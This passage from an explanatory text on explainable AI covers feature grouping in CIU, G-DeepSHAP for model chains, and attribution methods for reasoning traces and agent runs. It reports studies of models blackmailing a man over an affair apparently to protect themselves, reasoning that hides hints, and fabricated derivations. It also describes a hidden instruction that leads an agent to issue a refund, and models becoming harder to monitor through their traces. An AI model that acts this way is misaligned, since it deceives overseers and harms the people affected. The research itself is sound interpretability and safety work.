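| None of the three advantages | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0 |

The last row is the best argument for grouping. For this applicant, income has only modest importance and debt has none, because lower debt doesn't help anyone with a low income. Someone who looked at the features separately would miss that changing both together would raise the score from 0.1 to 0.8.

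An analyst can then explain the concept itself, using its own range as the denominator:

importance of debt within ability to pay = (range from changing debt) / (range from changing income and debt)

For the applicant in the middle row, debt's importance within ability to pay is 0.5/0.7 = 0.71, and income's is 0.2/0.7 = 0.29. The bank could tell this applicant that ability to pay matters most and is rather poor. If they ask why, the bank could add that debt is the larger part of it and is as bad as it could be. The levels are consistent, since 0.875 × 0.71 gives debt's overall importance of 0.625.

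Främling applied the method to a neural network that identified a flower as *Iris virginica*. Petal length had an importance of 0.64 and petal width 0.45, but together they had 0.90, less than their sum. For the *Iris setosa* output, the petal features had importances of 0.31 and 0.06 separately and 0.41 together, slightly more than their sum. A group's importance therefore has to be measured with new queries.

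Groups are most useful when a model has many inputs. Främling's example model predicts the prices of houses in Ames, Iowa, from 80 features. A chart with 80 bars would be unreadable, and overlapping features can each look unimportant although they matter together. Främling used common sense to group features into concepts such as "garage", "basement" and "house condition", then explained an expensive house first by concept and then by the features within "house condition". The same concepts can be used to compare two houses. The basement of a house priced at $740,222 was rated "about 14% better" than that of one priced at $568,000. Främling concedes that the meaning of 14% may be unclear to a reader. It is the difference in utility multiplied by the importance, so it describes the basement's effect on the predicted price, not its quality.

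The analyst chooses the groups, and the model may compute nothing that corresponds to them. The analyst could just as well combine income with the repayment record and call the pair "reliability". For the applicant with all three advantages, reliability would have an importance of 1 and debt 0.625. The main heading of the explanation would change from "ability to pay" to "reliability", although nothing about the bank had changed. Anjomshoae and colleagues consider this freedom an advantage, because the explainer can try other words if the listener doesn't understand. It also lets a lender put an awkward feature in a group with a harmless name.

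### Hierarchies of concepts

Patil and Främling use an idea from game theory, called a levels structure, to describe concepts at several levels. The lowest level contains the separate features. Each higher level merges groups from the level below, until a single group contains everything. In their car example, three features make up "comfort", "comfort" and another feature make up "tech", and "tech" and "price" make up the overall judgement. They suggest that an expert in the field should choose the groups, and that different users might want different ones.

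The theory fits the method only loosely. One axiom that Patil and Främling list requires the combined value of two separate groups to equal the sum of their individual values. They acknowledge that this does not hold for nonlinear models, which include most models that people need explained.

The car data come from an older rule-based system that computed "price", "comfort" and "tech" before reaching its verdict. Patil and Främling trained a random forest to reproduce the verdicts and explained it with the same concepts, though the forest may not compute any of them. If the forest gave the same verdict as the old system for every car, CIU would produce the same charts for both, even if only the old system used the concepts as stages in its decision.

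Contributions can also be grouped by adding them up. When the applicant with all the advantages is compared with all applicants, income contributes 0.2875 and debt 0.1875, so ability to pay would contribute 0.475. Chen and colleagues use this approach for models that predict Alzheimer's disease and the stage of breast tumours from the activity of thousands of genes. They add up the contributions of genes in the same biological pathway, and rescale the sums where pathways overlap to avoid counting genes twice. Earlier research had linked several of the leading pathways to the diseases, which makes the explanations plausible but doesn't show that they describe the models correctly.

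Summing contributions can also hide a group's importance, because positive and negative contributions cancel. The boy on the *Titanic* had no siblings aboard, which raised his predicted chance of survival, and no parents aboard, which lowered it. Patil and Främling's concept "family" therefore had an influence close to zero, but an importance of 0.50, second only to his age.

Almost no one has tested whether any of this helps readers. Patil and Främling ask in their title if groups of features aid explainability, but they only generated explanations for two data sets and did not test them on people. In 2024 Främling still listed user studies as future work. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human Decision Support System in the Medical Domain* reports three user studies of CIU, LIME and SHAP, but the explanations highlighted parts of images from a capsule camera in the stomach, so the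 studies offer little evidence about hierarchies of named concepts.

### Passing contributions back through a chain

Some intermediate steps already exist and don't have to be invented for the explanation. In the case of the Austrian customer, Dun & Bradstreet assessed their credit, and the telephone operator used that assessment to decide whether to give them a contract. If the operator had explained only its own stage, the customer would have learned that their credit rating was too low, but not why.

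Chen and colleagues developed a method called G-DeepSHAP for such chains. It explains the last model first, which gives each of that model's inputs a share of the credit for the final output. Some of those inputs are the outputs of earlier models, so the method then divides their credit among the earlier models' inputs, and continues until it reaches the original features. For a chain of k models, an applicant x and a baseline b, the recursion is

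ψₖ = φ(hₖ)

ψᵢ = φ(hᵢ) × [ ψᵢ₊₁ / (fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(b)) ]

Here hᵢ is the i-th model, and fᵢ is the output of the chain after i models. φ(hᵢ) contains the contributions of that model's inputs to each of its outputs, and ψᵢ contains the credit those inputs receive for the final result. The fraction in brackets is the final credit per unit of change in an intermediate output. If a model has several outputs, the method converts the contributions to each one into final credit separately, then adds up the results.

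Suppose a bank reaches its familiar scores in two stages. It first calculates an ability score, A = I × D, and then

score = 0.1 + 0.2 I + 0.1 R + 0.5 A

The analyst compares an applicant who has all three advantages with one who has none. In the last stage, income contributes 0.2, the record 0.1 and the ability score 0.5. The ability score rises from 0 to 1, so each unit of change in it is worth 0.5. Income and debt each account for 0.5 of that rise, so each receives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 through the ability score. The totals are 0.45 for income, 0.25 for debt and 0.10 for the record, which add up to 0.8, the difference between the two applicants' scores.

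The total credit stays the same at every stage because the method requires the contributions of each model's inputs to add up to the change in that model's output. If an intermediate output changed by 4 units and received 0.2 of the credit, each unit carries 0.05. The contributions of the inputs to the model that produced it must sum to 4 units, so together those inputs receive exactly 0.2. Chen and colleagues prove by induction that the total is preserved in chains of any length. To compare an applicant with a population, they repeat the calculation for many baselines and average the results.

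Their implementation is not model-agnostic, because it uses the models' internals to compute the contributions quickly, with separate procedures for decision trees, neural networks and linear models. The recursion works with any method whose contributions add up, so a company could explain its own stage using only queries. But someone must be able to observe what passes between the stages.

### A fraud score, a credit score and a bank

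Chen and colleagues tested the method on applications by American homeowners for credit secured on their homes. The aim was to predict whether an applicant would repay within two years. They divided 22 features among three simulated companies. One calculated a fraud score with boosted trees, and another calculated a credit score with a neural network. The third, a bank, combined both scores with its own features in a second set of boosted trees.

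When they explained only the bank's model, the two scores were among the most important inputs, but an applicant couldn't have seen what determined them. After they passed the contributions back, the fraud score relied heavily on the age of the applicant's oldest credit account, and the credit score on how recently the applicant had missed payments. Strangely, a *low* number of months since the last missed payment counted in an applicant's favour, possibly because the data set uses negative numbers for people who have never missed one. If so, the applicant would need to know about this coding to understand the explanation.

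In a real chain, the companies would not have to reveal their models to one another. The bank would tell each agency how much credit its score had received, and the agency would divide that credit among its own features and send back the result. The companies would have to cooperate and use the same people as baselines. The bank would also have to trust the agencies, because an agency could shift credit from an embarrassing feature to another without changing the total.

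To check the contributions, the researchers took the five features with the largest positive contributions, replaced their values with baseline values, and measured how far the prediction fell. They did the same for the largest negative contributions, expecting the prediction to rise. G-DeepSHAP did about as well as KernelSHAP and IME, another method that estimates Shapley values by sampling, and was several orders of magnitude faster. It did much better than LIME and was roughly ten times faster. The researchers could make this comparison because they had all three models and could send altered applications through the entire chain. The test covers only the original features, so it doesn't show whether the method gave the fraud and credit scores the right shares.

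The results were similar for a neural network that extracted features from handwritten digits and passed them to boosted trees. G-DeepSHAP was about ten times faster than the model-agnostic methods, did better than KernelSHAP and LIME, and matched IME.

The last stage of a chain can also calculate the model's error. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths from health surveys, then changed the units of body weight in some later surveys from kilograms to pounds. Contributions to the error revealed the problem for people who had died, because the inflated weights led to many wrong predictions. The problem was hard to see for survivors, because the model treated a higher weight as protective and became more confident in a correct prediction.

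### The price of speed

G-DeepSHAP only approximates the Shapley values of the whole chain. Suppose another bank awards two points for a high income and one for low debt, then adds 0.5 to the score of anyone with at least two points. Only people with a high income qualify, so debt never affects the score. When an applicant with both advantages is compared with one who has neither, the exact Shapley values are 0.5 for income and 0 for debt. G-DeepSHAP divides the 0.5 in proportion to the points, giving income 0.33 and debt 0.17.

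This breaks the dummy axiom, which requires a contribution of zero for a feature that never affects the output. It also breaks implementation invariance, which requires identical explanations for two systems with identical outputs. If the bank dropped the points and added 0.5 for a high income, every score would stay the same, but debt's contribution would fall from 0.17 to 0.

Chen and colleagues prove that the approximation is exact if every model in the chain is linear, except when an intermediate output equals the baseline's. Calculating the exchange rate would then require dividing by zero, so the method sets the rate to zero. For example, if a high income adds two points and a past default removes two, the total doesn't change and neither feature receives any credit.

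Because of these weaknesses, Chen and colleagues recommend the method mainly for finding faults in models and suggesting scientific questions. For high-stakes decisions they prefer exact methods or readable models, but they note that neither may be feasible when several companies keep their models secret. An applicant refused by such a chain of models might have to choose between an approximate explanation and one that stops at the credit score.

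### One set of answers, several possible systems

The two-stage bank, which calculates the ability score first, gives the same scores as a bank that evaluates the original formula in one step. An analyst can calculate the one-step bank's Shapley values from queries alone. With the applicant with no advantages as the baseline, they were 0.45 for income, 0.25 for debt and 0.10 for the record. Passing contributions back through the two-stage bank produced the same values.

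The two-stage bank gives the same answer to every query as the one-step bank, just as the bank that looked up its scores in a table did. An analyst who can query only the whole system therefore cannot use Shapley values, LIME, anchors, counterfactuals or CIU to find out whether it calculates an ability score.

Nor could the analyst tell which intermediate quantity a system uses, even if they knew that there was one. A third bank might start with debt alone, calculating a multiplier M = 0.2 + 0.5 D, and then

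score = 0.1 + M × I + 0.1 R

This again gives the same eight scores, and passing contributions back through its stages still gives 0.45, 0.25 and 0.10. The banks differ only in their intermediate stages, where the ability score receives a credit of 0.5 and the multiplier 0.25. G-DeepSHAP can report those figures because someone has already specified the stages.

More queries would not help, since eight already cover every possible applicant. Rizzo and colleagues propose measuring the "explanatory potential" of evidence by how much of a model's chain of steps it affects, but for SHAP they suggest using the share of all possible inputs that the analyst has queried. By that measure, the eight queries would have the highest possible explanatory potential, although they reveal nothing about the steps.

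An auditor needs the intermediate values to tell the three banks apart. For an applicant with a low income and low debt, the ability score would be 0 and the multiplier 0.7, and the one-step bank would have neither. Even a record of these values may not be enough, because a bank could calculate an ability score, store it and then ignore it. The auditor can test for this by changing the stored value and rerunning the remaining stage. For the applicant with all three advantages, changing the ability score from 1 to 0 should lower the final score from 0.9 to 0.4. If the final score stays at 0.9, the bank isn't using the ability score.

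## Reasoning traces and agent runs

The three banks in the last section gave identical answers and differed only in intermediate stages that no query could reveal. A language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers seems to remove this difficulty. The written reasoning is called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. The model generates each word from the prompt and everything it has written so far, so an analyst can cut the trace off at any sentence, change that sentence and let the model continue. An agent, which is a language model that also takes actions such as searching the web or issuing a refund, leaves a similar record of its actions and their results.

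An analyst can rerun these records to find out which step changed the outcome, but rerunning them can't establish whether the text describes the computation that produced the answer.

### Resampling from one sentence onward

Suppose a bank's chatbot writes "I should check whether the debts are affordable", then works out that repayments take 20% of the applicant's income, and recommends approval. One way to measure the first sentence's effect is to stop the model right after it and force an answer. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used this test on mathematical reasoning and found that calculations shifted the answer most. But the test understates the effect of plans. A model forced to answer right after writing that it should check the debts hasn't checked them yet, so the sentence seems to have no effect.

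Their main method therefore lets the model finish. For a sentence S, the analyst generates 100 continuations that start just after S, and 100 that start just before it, in which the model writes some other sentence T in its place. The analyst drops the continuations in which T means much the same as S, and compares the final answers:

importance of S = D( p(answer | T replaces S, T unlike S) ‖ p(answer | S) )

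D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

D(p ‖ q) = the sum, over all answers a, of p(a) × ln( p(a) / q(a) )

If the chatbot recommends approval in 90 of 100 continuations with the sentence and 50 of 100 without it, the sentence's importance is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51.

Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 model. They chose ten hard mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work were more important than sentences that recalled facts or calculated. This is probably because a plan usually determines the calculations that follow, so the model redoes a calculation if the analyst removes it.

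Twenty traces from one model are a small sample. The researchers also measured how sentences affect one another by blocking the model's attention to each sentence in turn. This method requires access to the model's internals. Its results correlated with those from resampling in 19 of the 20 traces, but the average correlation was only 0.20, so the two methods often rank sentences differently.

The divergence also ignores direction. A sentence that cut approvals from 50 to 10 in 100 would have the same importance, 0.51, as the one that raised them to 90. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, criticise this and add that shifts among irrelevant answers can inflate the number. They use a signed difference instead, which they call the advantage:

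advantage of a step = P(original answer | trace including the step) − P(original answer | trace before the step)

For the chatbot's sentence, the change in probability is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Researchers ran 50 continuations from every step in solutions by small Qwen3 models, and called a step consequential if it very probably changed the probability of the final answer by more than 0.1. Only about 2% of steps in the smallest model's solutions were consequential. Two steps in one trace opened with a suspected mistake. The first left the probability of the final answer unchanged, while the second uncovered a sign error and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%.

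When this model used its longer reasoning mode and answered correctly, calculations and expressions of doubt were among the steps most often consequential. *Thought Anchors* found that plans mattered more than calculations, but that result may depend on the model or on the measure. A step can be logically necessary even if its advantage is zero. For example, the chatbot's answer depends on the repayments, but if it always works them out correctly at that point, writing them down doesn't change the expected answer.

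Many tools skip the resampling and have another language model read the trace and judge which steps mattered. Du and colleagues found that the best such judge achieved one-ninth of the highest score that measurement noise allows. Models they trained for the task reached about half of that maximum on incorrect solutions, but only 10% to 20% on correct ones.

### When a removed idea comes back

If an analyst deletes "I should check whether the debts are affordable", the chatbot may write the same thing two sentences later. The recommendation then stays the same, so the idea looks unimportant. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports this problem with edits to single steps. The model could often recover the answer from the other steps even after the researchers altered an important one.

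Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, deal with it by resampling repeatedly until the idea stays away. They call the number of attempts the sentence's resilience. They then compare the answers using only the continuations in which the idea never returns:

importance++ of S = D( p(answer | no replacement or later sentence resembles S) ‖ p(answer | S) )

One test used a scenario in which models threaten to expose a man's affair, apparently to protect themselves. It covered 20 traces ending in blackmail from each of four models. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after one to four attempts to remove them, and their removal barely changed the outcome (an importance of about 0.001 to 0.003). Plans to use the affair as leverage had a larger effect. The original measure from *Thought Anchors* had shown little difference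 between the two kinds of sentence.

Macar and colleagues conclude that self-preservation doesn't meaningfully drive the blackmail, but their experiment supports only the narrower claim that the written statements about survival don't drive it. The test wouldn't detect a tendency that the model never puts into words. Selecting continuations in which an idea never returns is another weakness, because they may differ from the rest in other ways that also affect the answer.

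The same study casts doubt on experiments that insert handwritten sentences into a trace. Inserting handwritten expressions of doubt or ethical concern hardly changed the blackmail rate. When the researchers instead generated many possible next sentences from the model and kept one that expressed the same concern, the rate sometimes fell to zero. The handwritten sentences often clashed with the surrounding text, and the model ignored them or soon wrote something that overrode them. A small effect from an artificial edit is therefore weak evidence that an idea doesn't matter.

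### Removing sentences from a fixed trace

Resampling takes a lot of compute. Traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences, so sampling 100 continuations from each sentence would mean generating more than 14,000 per trace. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, AttriCoT, that generates no new text. It estimates how much each sentence contributed to the particular words the model went on to write.

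It first splits the prompt, trace and answer into units, such as sentences, and removes them one at a time. It then runs the model on each shortened text and records the log probability of every later unit, averaged over its tokens (words or parts of words). Finally, it fits a linear model for each unit t:

average log probability of t = γ + the sum, over earlier units j, of β(j, t) × [1 if j is present, 0 if removed]

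The coefficient β(j, t) is the contribution of unit j to unit t. If the chatbot's recommendation has an average log probability of −0.2 with the sentence about debts and −0.9 without it, the sentence contributes 0.7. With S units in the prompt and T in the output, the method needs only S + T passes through the model to compute the contributions for every pair of units.

This is LIME's regression applied to a trace, but the default version removes only one unit at a time. Without a penalty on the coefficients, the regression fits exactly, and each coefficient equals the drop caused by removing that unit. As with the loan, changing one thing at a time mishandles interactions. If two sentences both state that repayments take 20% of income, removing either one changes little because the other remains, so both can receive a contribution near zero. A second version also removes random pairs. It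 takes twice the computation and improved the scores on school mathematics problems by less than 1%.

The researchers tested the rankings by removing the highest-ranked units, up to 20% of the earlier text, and measuring how far the log probability fell. On the school problems (GSM8K), they report gains of up to 15–30% over *Thought Anchors* and 70–165% over asking a language model to rank the units. Their detailed results show smaller gains over the strongest version of each method.

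| Model that wrote the traces | Gain over the better *Thought Anchors* version | Gain over the best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DS-Llama-8B | 18% | 70% |
| DS-Qwen-14B | 19% | 41% |
| DS-Qwen3-8B | 12% | 123% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3% | 131% |

The comparison is with the attention-blocking method from *Thought Anchors*, so it doesn't show that AttriCoT beats resampling. The test also favours AttriCoT, because the test scores methods by the same quantity that AttriCoT estimates. On logic puzzles the two methods scored almost the same, and attention-blocking scored slightly better for one model.

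AttriCoT needs the probability of every token in a text the analyst supplies, so it can't be used with services that return only text. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer an alternative for such services in *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution*. They collect several solutions to the same problem, mark which ones reach the right answer, and score each step by how closely it matches steps in the correct solutions. When they used the scores to show models where to look for mistakes, the success rate of corrections was up to 13.5% higher than with feedback on the answer alone. But because the score measures resemblance rather than influence, an unusual step can score low even if it is correct and led to the answer.

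### Which step made an agent fail?

Suppose a customer-service agent receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund the customer and issues the payment. The payment does the damage, but the agent has already made the decision. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) finds the decisive step by holding the earlier steps fixed, sampling the agent's choice at one step again and letting the run continue. Repeating this many times shows how often the run still ends badly.

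The difficulty is that redrawing one step also redraws every later step. Suppose that when the agent reaches the refund decision, it chooses the refund 30% of the time, and always issues the payment if it does.

| Rerun from | Runs ending in a wrong refund | Apparent effect of the step |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up the order | 30% | 0.7 |
| Deciding on the refund | 30% | 0.7 |
| Issuing the payment | 100% | 0 |

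The lookup appears as important as the decision only because rerunning it makes the agent decide again. Shah's rule is to choose the last step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero, which here is the decision.

This rule finds the last step at which the run could still be corrected, which may come after the original mistake. If the agent reviewed each payment and cancelled a wrong one in a fifth of reruns, the rule could select the review instead of the original decision. The selected step can also depend on the number of reruns, because a small effect at a late step may become statistically clear only with more reruns.

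Some runs fail only if two steps both go wrong. Suppose each step goes wrong independently 30% of the time, and both went wrong in the run under study. If the analyst redraws both steps, the run fails 9% of the time, so the effect to be divided between them is 1 − 0.09 = 0.91. Rerunning from the first step gives an effect of 0.91 and rerunning from the second gives 0.70, which add up to 1.61 rather than 0.91.

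Shapley values divide the 0.91 between the steps without counting any of it twice. Holding one step at its mistake raises the failure rate from 0.09 to 0.30 if the other step is redrawn, and from 0.30 to 1 if the other is also held. Each step is assigned the average of these two increases, 0.21 and 0.70, which is 0.455. In a test with these probabilities, Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps, and about zero for a third step that played no part.

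For this test, Shah planted the cause in a small artificial system. The test checks that the program calculates correctly, but doesn't show how often the method finds the decisive step in real agent runs. Rerunning a real agent also requires simulated tools, because the real ones would send the refund again.

The methods need different kinds of access, and their numbers measure different things.

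| Source | Access needed | What a step's number measures |
|---|---|---|
| Bogdan and colleagues, Macar and colleagues | Ability to continue an edited trace many times | Change in the distribution of final answers |
| Du and colleagues | The same | Change in the probability of the original answer |
| Wei and colleagues | Token probabilities for a supplied text | Fall in the probability of a later sentence |
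| Liu and colleagues | Several full solutions, and which are correct | Resemblance to steps in correct solutions |
| Shah | Recorded states, the same model, simulated tools | Change in the probability of failure |

### Benchmarks for agents

The best-known collection of failed agent runs is Who&When. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes it as containing 184 runs, each labeled with its earliest critical error. Shah reports that language-model judges found the right step about 14% of the time at best. Naming the right agent in a team is easier, because one agent may take many of the steps. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) therefore reports step accuracy and agent accuracy separately.

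The label marks the *earliest* decisive error, while Shah's rule picks the *latest* step that could still have changed the outcome, so both could be right about the same run and name different steps. *DeFA* (2026) selects a step by whether a correct action there would have turned failure into success. In its example, an agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another compares two rankings at step 16, and the wrong count appears at step 19. *DeFA* selects step 16, which matches the label. However, a language model judges what would have happened, and nobody reruns the agents to check. The labels are uncertain too. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes step-level labels as costly and often ambiguous.

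*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a larger benchmark of 1,351 runs, which also includes successful actions and refusals of unsafe requests. Each run has a label for the main cause of a particular action, such as a user's instruction or a malicious message returned by a tool. The paper tests two simple methods. One reveals the run step by step and records how much each step raises the probability of the action. The other removes one step at a time, as AttriCoT does. The table shows how often each method ranked the labelled cause first. The distance rows combine the results for the three kinds of action.

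| Runs | Number | Revealing steps in order | Removing one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful actions | 409 | 62% | 37% |
| Unsafe actions | 531 | 34% | 54% |
| Refusals | 409 | 15% | 70% |
| Cause just before the action | 511 | 45% | 92% |
| Cause further back | 838 | 32% | 30% |
| All | 1,349 | 37% | 54% |

Removing one step looks much better overall, but only because of runs in which the cause comes immediately before the action. Some of these runs are almost trivial because they have only two candidates. When the cause is further back, both methods are right less than a third of the time, possibly because later steps repeat information from the cause, so the action stays likely after the cause is removed. The labels came from an annotation process that relied on language models, and the researchers acknowledge that some runs have other plausible explanations.

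Feature attribution can still summarise many runs at once. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, had a language model check 50 airline-booking runs for six kinds of fault, such as choosing the wrong tool or losing track of a booking's state. Runs in which the agent lost track succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for the others. The researchers then trained a simple model to predict success from the six faults, and SHAP ranked losing track second in importance. This ranking explains the simple model's predictions across all the runs, but it can't show where a particular run went wrong or whether the fault caused the failure.

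### Does the written reasoning describe the computation?

A model's written reasoning can influence its answer while leaving out something that shaped the reasoning. Macar and colleagues showed this using multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They collected 40 traces in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, then removed the hint from each question and added increasingly long portions of the trace below it. The more of the trace the model received, the more often it gave the hinted answer. The bias usually built up gradually. Traces written with the hint also contained the word "Wait" 30% less often, a sign that the model reconsidered less.

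Such omissions were common in earlier models. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time on average. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested for contradictions without planting hints, by asking models whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. Some models gave arguments for "yes" both times. Such unfaithful reasoning occurred at rates of up to 13% in production models, but only 0.04% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning turned on. The two results for Claude are compatible, because a model can avoid contradicting itself and still omit what influenced it.

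A model can also write a trace after its answer is effectively settled. Du and colleagues gave a small Qwen3 model 100 moral dilemmas, with and without a cue suggesting an answer. The share of traces with at least one consequential step was 58% without the cue and 15% with it. When given the cue, the model agreed with it 95% of the time. Even a sentence that mentioned the cue could leave the probability of the answer unchanged.

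In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave two small Qwen3 models puzzles that required looking up a chain of facts about invented words and writing down each intermediate result. They replaced the model's internal activations at one written result with activations from a run in which that result was different. If the model was using the result, its answer should have changed to a specific new word. For the larger model, this happened 76.9% of the time, compared with 88.2% when they edited the visible text instead. They conclude that text edits overstate how much the model relies on its written steps.

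Part of this gap may come from the method. Even when the researchers replaced the activations for the original fact in the prompt, the answer changed as expected only 83% of the time, so some failures probably don't mean that the model ignored the step. The smaller model's results are a clearer warning, because its rate fell from 68% on two-step puzzles to 30% on six-step ones even though it wrote out every step. The experiment covers one artificial task, and an outside auditor without access to the activations couldn't repeat it.

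Checking that the written steps lead to the right answer doesn't show that the model used those steps, either. Yang (2026), in *TRUE*, gave reasoning steps to a separate program that could not see the original problem. For school mathematics, the program recovered 98.1% of the answers the model had got right, compared with 38.5% for questions that required looking up facts. A high score shows only that someone could reach the answer by following the steps. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), Anthropic's researchers traced the internal circuits of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found cases where it had made up a plausible derivation to support an answer it had been given.

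Reasoning traces may become less informative in newer models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how well models reason without writing anything down and how far they can control what they write. Better pretraining and some architectural changes improved unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control over written reasoning. OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects more capable models to be harder to monitor through their traces. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (September 2026) relayed a report that the company's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique for reasoning outside the usual sequence of written steps. Analysts could not study that reasoning by removing or resampling sentences,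 because it is not written down.

Outsiders have little systematic evidence about how faithful current models' reasoning traces are. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, and that Anthropic and OpenAI measure faithfulness differently. It cites an external evaluation of 18 frontier models as a possible way to compare them. The choice of test would still matter, because training that improves a model's score on one measure of faithfulness may not improve its score on another (*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, 2026).

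## Whether the explanation matches the model

Choosing a test of faithfulness is also hard for explanations of ordinary predictions. An analyst can compare a surrogate's predictions with the model's on new inputs, remove the features that an explanation ranks highest and see how the output changes, or try the explanation method on a model whose workings are known. Any of these tests can pass a poor explanation or fail a good one.

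### Agreement on new inputs

To measure a surrogate's fidelity, an analyst needs new inputs, because the surrogate may match the copies used to fit it partly by chance. The usual measure is

disagreement = the average of (g(z) − f(z))² over the new inputs z

The inputs used to compare surrogates can determine which one looks better. Over all eight kinds of loan applicant, the disagreement is 0.016 for the surrogate that weighted everyone equally and 0.029 for the one that gave more weight to people similar to the applicant with all three advantages. For that applicant alone, the disagreement is still 0.016 for the first surrogate but only 0.0004 for the second.

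A good average fit over a neighbourhood can also hide a poor fit at its centre, as Burger (2026) found in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*. Burger trained a neural network to separate two interlocking half-moons of points, then picked 50 locations where the network gave the two classes nearly equal probability (between 0.49 and 0.51). For each location, Burger made 3,000 copies with random noise added and fitted a logistic regression to the network's outputs. The table compares the regressions with the network on 4,500 new copies per location.

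| Distance from the explained input | Share of copies | Squared disagreement | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.580 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.795 |
| All copies | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.742 |

Disagreement between the explanation and the model was twice as high near the explained input as it was overall. The overall figure barely reflects this because so few copies fell near that input. The noise had a standard deviation of 1 in each of two directions, so the expected share of copies within a distance r of the input is 1 − exp(−r²/2), or 4.4% for r = 0.3. With ten features and the same noise, fewer than two copies in a billion would fall that close.

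The last column compares the surrogate with a constant prediction, the network's average probability on the copies used for fitting:

skill = 1 − (disagreement of the surrogate) / (disagreement of the constant)

A skill of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no improvement on the constant, and a negative value means the constant did better. Close to the explained input, the surrogate removed only about a quarter of the constant's error. The R² that Bouyahia and Kalogeratos used for their decision trees is nearly the same measure, but its constant is the model's average output on the test inputs.

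LIME may be more accurate than these figures indicate, because all 50 inputs lay on the boundary between the two classes, where the network's answer changes fastest, and the regressions, unlike LIME, gave no extra weight to nearby copies. A narrower neighbourhood would probably have produced a better fit close to the input. The experiment does show why an analyst should report the error near the input separately.

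SHAP's contributions describe one person at a time, so they can't directly predict anyone else's score. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, turn these contributions into predictions. For each feature, they plot its contributions to many people's scores against its values and average them into a curve. They then predict a new person's score by reading each feature's contribution from its curve and adding the contributions up. Across 13 real data sets and four kinds of model, the predictions had an average R² of 0.798 for SHAP and 0.540 for LIME. Much of LIME's shortfall arose because its penalty on large coefficients shrinks them. Rescaling the curves with a regression raised the average R² to 0.762 for LIME and 0.823 for SHAP.

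SHAP also beat partial dependence plots, which had an R² of 0.702. These plots show the average prediction at each value of a feature. But when Selbæk and Hammer generated data with independent features, the plots did slightly better than SHAP in all five designs. They had proved that adding up these plots gives the best possible sum of one-feature effects when features are independent.

The test only adds up separate effects, so an explanation gets no credit for reporting interactions. It also averages many explanations into each curve, which can hide errors in individual explanations.

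### People who could not exist

Agreement between a surrogate and a model is hard to interpret if the inputs used to measure it are impossible. Burger's second experiment counted how often such inputs occur, using five numerical features from US census records: age, education, weekly working hours, capital gains and capital losses. Burger made 5,000 copies of each of 250 people's records by adding Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. In 72.9% of the copies, at least one value was physically impossible, such as a negative capital gain or a working week of more than 168 hours. The figure was 73.2% when the noise preserved the correlations between features.

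Most of the violations came from capital gains and losses, which are often zero in these records and can't be negative. When both are zero, noise centred on zero makes each negative half the time. The chance that neither becomes negative is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so 75% of the copies would break a limit. The measured rates are a little lower, probably because some of the 250 people had gains or losses to begin with. Preserving correlations can't solve the problem, because half of the copies would still have negative values even if gains and losses always moved together.

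LIME's own sampler produced physically impossible values in only 0.2% of copies, but this test used different features. Four of the six were categories, such as occupation and marital status. The other two were age and weekly hours, which are usually far above zero, so Gaussian noise seldom makes them negative. Still, 5.3% of the copies had values outside the range in the training data, and nearly all had fractional numbers where the records have whole ones.

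Preserving correlations helps avoid unusual combinations. In a breast cancer data set, the average radius and perimeter of the measured cells are almost perfectly correlated. Burger set a detector to flag about a tenth of real cases. For these two features, it flagged 66.4% of copies made with independent noise and 11.7% of those made with correlated noise. For radius and texture, which are only weakly correlated, it flagged 7.5% and 7.3%, respectively.

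One way to avoid generating impossible people is to use real people's records. When Burger drew copies from the 150 census records most similar to each person, none broke a physical limit. This approach seems right for explaining how a model treats the people it is likely to be used on. A model's owner can also exploit unrealistic perturbations to obtain harmless-looking explanations.

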